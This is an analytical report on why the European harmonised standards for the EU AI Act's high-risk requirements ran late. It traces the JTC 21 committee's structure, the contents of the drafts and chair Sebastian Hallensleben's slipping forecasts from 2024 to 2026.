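# Sebastian Hallensleben on why the EU AI Act's harmonised standards ran late

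## What the standards are for and what Hallensleben said they would contain

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that writes the technical standards for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties fall on the providers of high-risk AI systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The standards should show those providers, in engineering terms, how to comply. They were originally due in April 2025, and the first came out in July 2026. Over those years Hallensleben gave many talks on what the standards would do and why they were taking so long.

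CEN and CENELEC are two of the three European standards organisations that the EU recognises, and their members are national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up JTC 21, their joint technical committee on AI, which Hallensleben chairs. The title slide of his *Europäischer Ansatz für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), from a June talk in Vienna, lists him as head of digitalisation and AI at VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. By 8 May 2025, the date on his *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025), he was Chief Trust Officer of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. He also co-chairs work on AI risk and accountability at the OECD. His OECD profile page, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, lists a doctorate in physics and an early career in IT for the financial and telecoms sectors.

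Several of the later slide decks move on from JTC 21 to measuring AI quality, which is Resaro's business, and one presents a Resaro project as a first step towards further standards. This is no reason to distrust Hallensleben's account of the committee, but he chairs it while working for a firm that probably gains when customers demand more testing.

Most of the evidence for his views comes from slides. They are from Vienna and a German webinar in mid-2024, Warsaw and a Standard Norway seminar in May 2025, Copenhagen in November 2025, and Nicosia in January 2026. CEN-CENELEC also published short reports of two keynotes in Shanghai. The slides are good evidence for dates and lists but poor evidence for his reasoning. For example, he listed "High profile of AI" as one reason for the committee's size, but the slide doesn't show how much weight he gave it, and anything he added aloud is missing.

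### How the law and the standards fit together

Hallensleben's basic description of the Act hardly changed from deck to deck. In Vienna, Hallensleben described it as "High-level requirements only", with the details to come from elsewhere, namely the standards. A year and a half later, *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond* (2026), the Nicosia deck, used the wording "Broad requirements only".

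This division of labour comes from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product safety law. *The Role of European Standardization for AI* (Hallensleben, 2025) explains it with a Commission slide. The law sets essential requirements, which define "the results to be attained, or the hazards to be dealt with", but leaves the technical solution open. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, then supply one. Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but does not give a test procedure.

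The same slide describes the standards as voluntary and adds that manufacturers can use other methods. The incentive to use the standards is a legal presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities must assume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains in its FAQ that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. A provider that takes another route has to show that it complies, article by article. If a standard is late, providers must still obey the law but lose the safest way of doing so, which presumably affects small companies with no compliance department most.

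### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, which is a formal order from the Commission. The Commission made its request for AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it to match the final text of the Act and set a new deadline.

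JTC 21's experts then draft the standards. Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors" to check that the work stays in line with the Act, but they do not write any of it. A complete draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies gather comments from anyone interested and vote. The committee then revises the text in response to the comments, a stage called comment resolution. In his timelines, Hallensleben labels this stage "mature content", which suggests he thought companies could rely on a draft for their own planning from this point.

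The national bodies give final approval in a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC loosened this step in October 2025 as part of the "exceptional package of measures" in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to Longterm Wiki's summary of that notice, a standard planned for delivery by the end of 2026 may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive.

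The standard is then published, and the national bodies issue the text unaltered as a national standard. Publication alone has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission first assesses whether the standard satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover, and only then cites it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to get this far, became applicable as a harmonised standard in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, about three months after its publication.

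### Who writes them

JTC 21 is large for a standards committee. In the July 2024 webinar *Europäische KI-Normung*, Hallensleben (2024) counted 140 experts working directly in the committee, 25 countries, and more than 1,000 experts at national level. The May 2025 slides list about 200 direct experts, with the other two figures unchanged. Later decks attribute the committee's "record size" to the range of stakeholders and applications and to public attention on AI.

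The work happens in five working groups:

- WG 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, writes no standards itself.
- WG 2, on operational aspects, has risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- WG 3, on engineering aspects, has data quality, bias and accuracy.
- WG 4, on foundational and societal aspects, has a broad document called the trustworthiness framework.
- WG 5 handles cybersecurity, together with ETSI (the third recognised European standards organisation), the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and another CEN-CENELEC committee, JTC 13.

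In 2024 two of these groups had convenors from France, and the others had convenors from Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Germany. A British convenor was possible because CEN and CENELEC are not EU bodies, and their members include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye.

Most experts join through a national "mirror committee", which forms its country's position. Others come in through ETSI, through liaison organisations or through European associations that speak for groups such as consumers. The national bodies hold the votes. At the webinar where Hallensleben presented the 2024 figures, Peter Deussen of Microsoft, who led the German mirror committee, had a slide listing the groups that dominated the discussion: civil society organisations, universities, the IT sector, consultancies and medical device makers. He appealed for companies from other industries to join.

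Hallensleben sees this breadth as part of what standardisation is meant to produce. In the Nicosia deck, Hallensleben gave standardisation "two deliverables". The visible one is a set of consistent technical documents, and the invisible one is the consensus of "all relevant stakeholders", which gives the documents their legitimacy. On that view, a committee that quickly produced good texts without the agreement of half its members would have done only part of its job.

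### The ten subjects

The Commission's request covers ten subjects, but JTC 21 is not writing a separate document for each. In September 2025 its secretariat gave member states an overview, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It lists five foundational standards: the trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Narrower standards on datasets, bias and computer vision supplement them. Deussen's webinar slides describe the trustworthiness framework as an overarching document for all the Act's requirements, so it presumably covers subjects without their own standard, such as human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) also lists several projects that JTC 21 shares with or takes over from the international bodies ISO and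 IEC.

| Subject in the request | Article of the Act | Main JTC 21 work on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | 9 | AI risk management |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | Datasets; bias |
| Record keeping (logging) | 12 | Trustworthiness framework; logging project with ISO/IEC |
| Transparency for users | 13 | Trustworthiness framework |
| Human oversight | 14 | Trustworthiness framework |
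| Accuracy | 15 | Trustworthiness framework; language processing; computer vision |
| Robustness | 15 | Trustworthiness framework; ISO/IEC documents on neural networks |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity |
| Quality management, with post-market monitoring | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework |

The list nearly grew. In mid-2024 Hallensleben's slides announced two more subjects, sustainable AI and generative AI. The 2025 request has neither.

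Hallensleben was most specific about the standards' content in his deck for Standard Norway, where he compared what the Act needs with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which the EU had ruled out as a basis. He said the Act needs risk to mean harm multiplied by the probability of harm, whereas the ISO standard treats risk as uncertainty. He also said the requirements have to apply to a product, not an organisation, and have to be measurable and enforceable rather than just good practice.

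Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre had gone through the subjects one by one in a 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. They agreed with Hallensleben on the main point, that the standards must deal with risks to individuals, whereas the existing international ones mostly protect the goals of the organisation using AI. For logging, they expected a minimum set of data points (timestamps, software versions, user actions) and rules for drawing up a logging plan. For datasets, they wanted methods for checking that the data were representative, correct and complete. They said the cybersecurity standard should deal with attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

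The scientists did not expect the standards to set numbers. The brief concedes, for one subject after another, that no general standard can prescribe the right measure for every system. A standard on accuracy would therefore tell the provider how to choose a metric and a threshold, how to measure against them and what evidence to keep, rather than require a figure such as 95%. A standard on human oversight would likewise govern how a provider selects and tests its oversight measures, but the provider would still have to pick them. The Act leaves the detail to the standards, which in turn leave a fair amount of it to the provider. That may be unavoidable when the same standards have to cover both a CV-screening tool and a medical scanner. It also conflicts somewhat with the demand for measurable requirements and gives experts plenty to argue about.

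### EN 18286, the first one finished

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is an example of such a standard. A quality management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures a company uses to make sure its products come out as they should. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. The draft that went to public enquiry in October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The definition does not include customer satisfaction, the usual concern of such systems.

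The draft's requirements follow the life of a system. A provider first identifies which legal requirements apply, writes a strategy for meeting them and decides what records to keep. Management adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities, and the provider must have the resources and competent staff to carry the policy out. The clauses on the product cover addressing its risks, defining the stages of its life cycle, design and development, verification and validation, data management, documentation and environmental sustainability. After release, the provider has to monitor the system in use, control changes and suppliers, report serious incidents and correct whatever does not conform. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, a process with no obvious counterpart in ordinary quality management.

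Small providers are not exempt, but they can implement the system on a smaller scale. A company that already runs a quality system under other rules, such as a medical device maker, can build the new requirements into that system.

The standard addresses most of the other subjects but does not settle them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it includes measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the contents of the draft suggest that these are mainly duties to have a process, and one of its annexes explains how it relates to the other harmonised standards. A provider that had EN 18286 in the summer of 2026 knew how to organise its compliance work but still lacked finished standards for much of the technical substance. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), the British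 standards body's announcement of 23 July, therefore overstated the standard's effect by describing it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not yet cited the standard, and a presumption applies only to the requirements that the cited standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* more carefully describes a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17.

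### What the standards leave to the Code of Practice

When people who follow AI policy hear of rules for complying with the Act, they often think of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products. From May 2025, Hallensleben's slide decks included a table distinguishing the Code from JTC 21's standards. The standards support Articles 8 to 15, on high-risk systems. They apply to all types of AI, late in the value chain, when someone turns the technology into a product for a particular use. The Code supports Articles 53 and 55 and covers only generative AI (his shorthand for general-purpose models). It applies early in the value chain, to the company that makes the model.

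If a firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's language model, the standards concern the firm and the Code concerns the model's maker. The Code and the standards are not entirely separate, because the Joint Research Centre's scientists wanted the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.

The two texts are also written under different procedures. The standards follow CEN-CENELEC's regulations, which Hallensleben called a "broadly applicable complex set", and national standards bodies in about 25 countries make the decisions. The AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, designed a custom process for the Code, hired outside facilitators and kept the final decision.

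Hallensleben's Copenhagen deck, *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025), describes both as voluntary but with a special status as the path to compliance "with legal certainty". The Commission's FAQ, however, reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

He at one point expected the two tracks to meet. The Warsaw slides of 8 May 2025 show the Commission starting a standardisation request based on the Code in the second half of that year. Six days later, the deck for Standard Norway listed the request only as a possibility, with no date, and the Copenhagen slides omitted it.

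## How his timetable moved from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Hallensleben expected JTC 21 to publish the high-risk standards by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he expected the public enquiries alone to last until about May, and he no longer gave a date for publication.

### What he forecast

In Vienna on 12 June 2024, Hallensleben said he planned for drafts by the end of that year and publication by the fourth quarter of 2025. That would leave companies about half a year before the Act's high-risk requirements took effect, which he expected in June 2026. Five weeks later, at a webinar held by the German standards bodies DIN and DKE, he gave the same timetable but described the dates as approximate, and moved the start of the requirements to 1 August 2026. He advised companies to comment on the drafts during enquiry from spring 2025 and apply the final standards from early 2026.

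Both timetables ran about eight months past the Commission's deadline of 30 April 2025, though neither mentions it. He was more open about this with the news service MLex. Brandstätter (2024), in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*, reported on 1 August that Hallensleben expected the standards by the end of 2025 and thought the April deadline would probably move. He had already given the same date in Vienna, although the article reads like news of a fresh delay.

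| Date and venue | Drafts and enquiry | Comment resolution | Publication | High-risk requirements apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June 2024, Vienna | Drafts by end of 2024 | No date | Q4 2025 at the latest | June 2026 |
| 17 July 2024, DIN/DKE webinar | Drafts by about end of 2024, enquiry from spring 2025 | No date | About end of 2025 at the latest | 1 August 2026 |
| 1 August 2024, MLex | No date | No date | End of 2025 | No date |
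| 8 and 14 May 2025, Warsaw and Standard Norway | Enquiries mostly from Q3 2025 | Mostly Q4 2025 and early 2026 | No date | August 2026 |
| November 2025, Copenhagen | Enquiries mostly starting November 2025 to February 2026 | Mostly Q2 2026 | No date | August 2026 (?) |
| 27 January 2026, Nicosia | Enquiries mostly November 2025 to May 2026 | No date | No date | August 2026 (?) |

By May 2025 the target for the drafts had passed. Hallensleben told the Warsaw workshop that a Commission review in February had led to a "shared understanding of remaining gaps". He now expected most enquiries from the third quarter, and he repeated this timeline to Standard Norway six days later. It no longer included a publication date. CEN-CENELEC had already told Euronews three weeks earlier that the work would "extend into 2026" (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

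The Copenhagen deck probably dates from November 2025, although its title slide is dated 15 September. Hallensleben noted on the deck's timeline that the quality management enquiry was "already underway", and that enquiry opened on 30 October, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Commission's standardisation page. JTC 21 held its plenary in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, so the September date is probably left over from an earlier version. Using it would suggest that he saw the autumn delay two months earlier than the evidence supports.

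The last change in the table, an apparent slip of three months, may not be a delay. In Copenhagen, Hallensleben expected the enquiries to *start* between November and February. In Nicosia he dropped the word "starting" and gave November to May. The enquiry on quality management lasted twelve weeks, and one that opened in late February would end in late May, so the two forecasts may describe the same schedule. But he also removed the date for comment resolution, which suggests that he had become less sure of what would follow.

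### The official deadlines

Sources disagree about when the standards were due, though nobody disputes that the Commission's request of May 2023 set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC formally reported "significant delays". On 14 January 2025 the Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which would change the deadline to 31 August 2025, with comments due by 11 February.

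The Commission adopted the new request, M/613, on 23 June 2025. It had meant to amend the old one, but there were so many changes that it repealed and replaced it instead. CEN-CENELEC still calls M/613 an amendment. The deadline in the adopted text is again 31 August 2025.

The presentation that the Council of the EU circulated that September gives the new deadline as August 2026 instead. The legal text should take precedence, so the presentation is probably wrong. The same slide also lists August 2026 as the month the high-risk requirements take effect, so someone may have mixed up the two dates.

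August 2026 looked more plausible than the actual deadline, which fell ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. The enquiry on quality management took twelve weeks. The Commission also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, so they could meet that deadline by submitting it about a week before the work itself was due. CEN-CENELEC had already told Euronews in April that it would not finish in 2025. The Commission had presumably kept the date from its January draft despite the delay in adopting the request.

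In October 2025, as part of their acceleration package, the technical boards of CEN-CENELEC set the target that mattered in practice, which was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The new request expires on 28 February 2027.

### How late each stage ran

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only requested standard that has completed the process, so it is the best test of the forecasts. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The closing date comes from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which a JTC 21 task group reviews. ETUC describes the draft as the first under the Commission's request to reach enquiry, so none of the enquiries that Hallensleben had expected "mostly from Q3" opened in that quarter.

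CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The presentation to the Council had correctly projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was one of the slower ones. CEN-CENELEC opened its enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 in the draft's catalogue entry. The original plan was odd, since it had the enquiry opening four days before the finished standard was due. The entry lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

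The risk management draft, prEN 18228, also reached enquiry only in May 2026. JTC 21 had finished it about five months earlier, in December, and sent it to the Commission first, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

The next table shows the delay in months. The entries for enquiry and comment resolution are ranges because Hallensleben dated those stages by quarter or season. For cybersecurity, the start of comment resolution is based on an assumed twelve-week enquiry, and the publication date is the catalogue's forecast.

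| Planned date | Slip for EN 18286 | Slip for prEN 18282 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enquiry from spring 2025 (webinar, July 2024) | 5 to 8 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Enquiry from Q3 2025 (May 2025 slides) | 1 to 4 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Comment resolution from Q4 2025 (May 2025 slides) | 1 to 4 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Publication by end of 2025 (2024 forecasts) | 6 months | 12 months |
| First official deadline, 30 April 2025 | 14 months | 20 months |
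| Second official deadline, 31 August 2025 | 10 months | 16 months |

For both standards, publication slipped by about as much as the start of enquiry, so almost all the delay arose before the enquiry, while the experts were still writing the drafts. In July 2024 Hallensleben allowed between seven and ten months from the start of enquiry to publication. EN 18286 took eight and a half, and the forecast for the cybersecurity standard implies eight. He seems to have judged the length of the formal procedure well but badly underestimated how long it would take to get a draft ready. However, the measures of October 2025 may have shortened the later stages, in which case his original estimate for them was also a little optimistic.

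The Copenhagen forecast already looked optimistic for some drafts when he gave it. ETUC's December newsletter reported that the groups on datasets and bias expected only a working draft by late 2025 or early 2026, and that the cybersecurity group was extensively redrafting its text after a Commission review. Those three drafts had little chance of starting an enquiry by February. He had said "mostly", which allows for exceptions, but these drafts covered three of the main subjects in the request.

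### How firms lost their half-year

Under the 2024 plan, companies would spend the first half of 2026 applying finished standards. Under the webinar's dates, they would have had seven months. But Hallensleben counted from a standard's publication, and the presumption of conformity starts only when the standard is cited in the Official Journal, which took another three months for EN 18286. With the same wait, a standard published at the end of 2025 would have carried the presumption from about the end of March 2026, four months before the requirements applied.

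In May 2025 he no longer planned for finished standards by the deadline. His timeline put formal approval and citation at an unspecified date after the requirements were due to start in August 2026. By early 2026 companies could expect only revised drafts, which he called "mature content". They would still have about half a year to prepare, but they would be working from a draft. This was a considerable change from the 2024 promise, though the enquiry dates alone do not show it.

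By Copenhagen, even the mature drafts were not due until the second quarter of 2026, one to four months before August. The Nicosia timeline gives no date for them, so the preparation time cannot be calculated from it.

EN 18286 came out about three weeks before August 2026. A twelve-week enquiry on the cybersecurity draft would have closed on 30 July, so companies would still have been commenting on it in the week before the law's requirements were due to apply. They avoided that deadline only because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

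### Where the drafts stand

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. As of early December 2026, EN 18286 is the only requested standard known to be finished.

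The latest full list of the others, dated July 2026, is in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards and quality. Some drafts may have advanced since then.

| Standard | Plan in December 2025 | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management, EN 18286 | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
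| Risk management, prEN 18228 | Finish draft by mid-December | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, as one document | Three separate drafts |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026, as second part of prEN 18229 | Missing from the July list of major drafts |
| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | New version before Christmas | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
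| Bias, prEN 18283, and datasets, prEN 18284 | Working drafts by late 2025 or early 2026 | Drafts |
| Computer vision, prEN 18281 | Comments on working draft until 17 December | Draft |
| Conformity assessment, prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | Draft |

The trustworthiness framework has changed most. In December 2025 it had two parts, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 it had separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency now in the second. The data sheet lists only "major" standards, so JTC 21 may well be covering accuracy and robustness in a document not listed there. Still, these are two of the ten subjects in the request, and it is unclear which text will cover them in general terms.

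JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026, but few of them help a provider comply with the Act. The data sheet highlights five. Three are technical reports, which set no requirements, one concerns the competence of professional AI ethicists, and the fifth is EN 18286. In July, JTC 21 was still drafting another technical report on how the standards fit together, partly to give companies something to work with if the standards came late.

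If the cybersecurity standard appears on 12 January 2027, it will miss the fourth-quarter 2026 target by twelve days and come less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires.

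## The causes he named and the remedies that were tried

### A short deadline and a slow start

The Commission's first deadline gave JTC 21 just under two years, from May 2023 to April 2025. Harmonised standards usually take longer. According to 2024 figures in CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), drafting took an average of 3.1 years for "homegrown" standards and 4.4 years for those that built on ISO and IEC work. A Commission evaluation put the whole process, from request to citation, at 6.1 years.

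EN 18286 took 3.1 years from request to adoption and 3.4 to citation, so it was not slow by the usual measure. The cybersecurity standard will have taken 3.6 years if it appears in January 2027. The comparison is rough because the drafting averages may start from a project's registration instead of the request, but counting from registration would make EN 18286 look quicker.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut the average standard-setting time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The original plan for AI was even faster, at about three years from request to citation. It called for delivery in April 2025, and submission and citation add 1.2 years on average, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*.

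*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) gives a median of 28.5 months from request to finished standard, which makes the deadline look more reasonable. But it cites CEN (2017), a set of rules with target deadlines, so the figure may be CEN's target rather than the time the work actually took.

JTC 21 also started slowly. At the July 2024 webinar where Hallensleben presented his timetable, he said that work on all the required documents was under way. Peter Deussen's slides from the same event describe the projects on quality management, conformity assessment, data quality, bias, computer vision and cybersecurity as "unter initialer Abstimmung", which probably means that members had not yet voted to start them formally, 14 months after the request. CEN's rules allow eight months from registration to an enquiry draft. At that pace, a project registered that summer would have reached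 enquiry in spring 2025, when Hallensleben expected the enquiries to begin. He seems to have assumed that very contentious drafts would move at CEN's target pace.

### What he listed, and what he added

Hallensleben twice presented a table of risks and remedies, at the 2024 webinar and in Copenhagen in November 2025.

| Problem | July 2024 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Limited bandwidth in European standardisation | Not listed as a problem |
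| International standards | Delays and uncertain content | Complex relationship, in content and timing |
| State of the field | Not listed | Work at the frontier of research; complex interplay between standards |
| The Act | High demands, room for interpretation, assessment of the drafts | Different interpretations; attempts to renegotiate the Act |
| Consensus | Sometimes difficult because interests diverge | Unusually broad interests; some stakeholders put their own first |

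The causes Hallensleben named in 2024 were circumstances, but by November 2025 he was also criticising participants' conduct. He said some tried to renegotiate the Act through the standards and some put their own interests above "the need to compromise". He attributed the time pressure to this conduct and to the range of interests, and did not mention the deadline.

By then he had watched the committee for another 16 months, so he may have seen more bad behaviour. He also had a missed timetable to explain, and getting people to compromise is a large part of a chair's job. The charge is hard to check because the slides name no company or group.

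### Why ISO/IEC 42001 would not do

The quickest way to produce a European standard is to adopt a finished international one. For quality management, the obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in late 2023 and which consultants and auditors were already selling services around. The EU ruled it out early, for the three reasons Hallensleben gave Standard Norway.

The first is the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act needs the definition in IEC Guide 51, which is harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an employer builds a tool to screen 10,000 applicants for 50 jobs, and the tool wrongly rejects 100 of them because illness left gaps in their CVs. The employer's objective is to make 50 good hires, and it can still find them among the other 9,900 applicants, so it could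 reasonably record a low risk under ISO 31000's definition.

Under the Guide 51 definition, the employer has to consider harm to the applicants. If 1% of applicants are wrongly rejected and the employer scores that harm at 5 on a ten-point scale, the risk per applicant is 5 × 0.01, or 0.05. A fix that halves the errors cuts the risk to 0.025, even if it slows hiring and makes the employer less certain of meeting its own objective. An employer could adopt fair treatment as one of its objectives, but the ISO 31000 definition doesn't require it to.

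Another mismatch is that a standard for organisations doesn't settle whether a product is safe, since a well-managed company can still sell an unsafe one. The last is that good practice is hard to enforce. For example, a recommendation to monitor a system suitably gives an inspector little to check.

JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standards on quality and risk management, with references to the ISO ones. According to Deussen's slides, the quality standard borrowed from ISO/IEC 42001 and from the medical device standard ISO 13485, and the risk standard would probably largely follow ISO 14971, which is also for medical devices. Because the EU's refusal came before Hallensleben's first forecasts, it helps explain why the work took a long time, but not why it took longer than he predicted.

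Bitkom, the German digital industry association, thought JTC 21 had made the work harder than necessary. In its 2025 position paper, *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*, it complained of over-detailed "homegrown European standards" and asked for fewer projects. It wanted quality management to build on ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001, and risk management on ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894. The first mismatch is a problem for the risk proposal, and Bitkom doesn't address it. More broadly, Bitkom suggested that JTC 21 write only the technical requirements the Act adds and let companies fit them into the systems they already run. That might have saved time, although an authority would still have needed a text covering everything in Article 17.

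The complaint about the number of projects seems fairer. On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC. The freeze was to last until the working group responsible had finished resolving comments on the requested standards. If, as Hallensleben said in 2024, nearly all of the committee's activity served the request, the freeze can't have freed many people.

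### Waiting for ISO and IEC

JTC 21 still wanted to reuse international work where it could. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, explains that this saves time and limits divergence between European and global standards. His slides list three remedies: "direct adoption" of an international text; "modified adoption", in which JTC 21 changes the text; and "parallel development", in which the European and international bodies work on one text together.

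Parallel development ties the European timetable to the international one, so in 2024 Hallensleben advised using it sparingly and adopting international standards only once they were nearly finished. JTC 21 followed that advice at least in part, declining joint development with ISO/IEC for two key standards, as ETUC reported in September 2024. Parallel development can be slow. ISO registered the draft of the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on 17 September 2025, but the three-month ballot opened only on 18 November, after a translation period.

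CEN-CENELEC's averages support his caution, since standards based on ISO and IEC work took 1.3 years longer. But international delays can't explain much of the slippage, because the drafts on datasets and bias were among the most delayed and JTC 21 was writing those itself.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, convenor of the cybersecurity working group, said in the webinar that the relevant international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a working draft. The Commission also wanted the text to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, but the standards for that law would come too late to help.

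### Unsettled research and linked drafts

A standard normally records methods that specialists have already tried. In his article, Hallensleben says standardisation in a new field usually starts only once research has reached some stability. He is writing about generative AI, but other speakers at the webinar described a similar problem with testing AI in general. Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, the German accreditation body, said there were hardly any scientifically sound test procedures for AI models, and that metrics and good reference data were missing. The experts therefore had to work out what a good test was while writing the requirement to use one.

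Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, likewise wrote that the regulator was asking for standards where no state of the art existed. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to AI systems' stochastic behaviour, their dependence on data, and immature evaluation methods. Smith also notes that European standards have run late before. The revision of the cement standard EN 197-1 has taken more than a decade, even though cement is a well-established technology.

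The drafts also depend on one another. Kilian and colleagues point out that better data can make a system more accurate, but tuning it for accuracy can entrench bias, so a change in one document may require changes in two others. Hallensleben's example was the clash between the safety and security "worlds". Safety specialists mostly worry about what a system may do to people, while security specialists mostly worry about what attackers may do to the system. Seyerlein-Klug warned that a consensus within JTC 21 could conflict with existing security standards.

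His two remedies here were weak. The first, CEN-CENELEC's work on AI since 2019, was more a head start than a remedy. The second was a technical coherence group. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the group had agreed on the kinds of problem to look for, such as inconsistent terminology and provisions that might belong in another document. It still expected issues that could leave gaps and overlaps between the working groups' drafts, two of which were due to go to enquiry within weeks.

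The drafts on bias and datasets were slow, while EN 18286, which mostly prescribes processes, came first. That fits the explanation that the necessary research was missing. The delay to the risk management standard fits it less well and looks more like the result of disagreement. That standard is also largely about process and had a model in ISO 14971, yet late in 2025 the experts were still working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", presumably demands to look again at earlier decisions.

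### Disputes over what the Act means

Hallensleben listed disagreements over what the Act required and over how much detail the Commission would demand before citing a standard. Even experts who agreed on the engineering could disagree on these points. Attempts to "re-negotiate" the Act go beyond disagreement over its meaning. A group that had failed to narrow a duty in Parliament might, for example, try again through a definition in a standard. Other members then have to notice and object, and the drafters have to return to a clause they had left.

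But the line between interpreting the Act and renegotiating it isn't sharp. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) finds that many of the value judgements end up in the standards. The Act does not specify, for instance, how much unfairness between groups is acceptable in a hiring tool. The experts writing the standards have to argue about that, and the losing side may well call the result a renegotiation. Gornet also finds that fundamental rights confused the technical specialists and that standards bodies avoided hard choices by staying general. The trustworthiness framework therefore risked repeating the law.

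Hallensleben's main remedy was to involve the Commission early. Its officials attended the working groups, and the Joint Research Centre wrote papers on controversial topics. The Commission also assessed drafts itself instead of using the outside consultants who normally check whether a standard is fit for citation.

The Commission's early check probably prevented some late refusals, but it added work before the enquiry. In November 2025 Commission officials said they would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. The cybersecurity group had already finished its discussions with the other groups when it had to redraft in response to the Commission's comments, and the finished risk management draft waited about five months for its enquiry. If the Commission would otherwise have rejected these texts later, the early check saved time overall, but forecasts of when enquiries would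 open had to allow for it.

### Consensus as a product

In his article, Hallensleben counts consensus as one of standardisation's "two deliverables" because it gives standards their legitimacy. A law is legitimate because elected institutions adopt it, but standards committees are not democratic, so their legitimacy has to come from including everyone affected and continuing until most of them agree. He says there is no exact threshold for "most", but that people generally take it to be "close to unanimity". The chair and secretary must also seek out groups that are missing.

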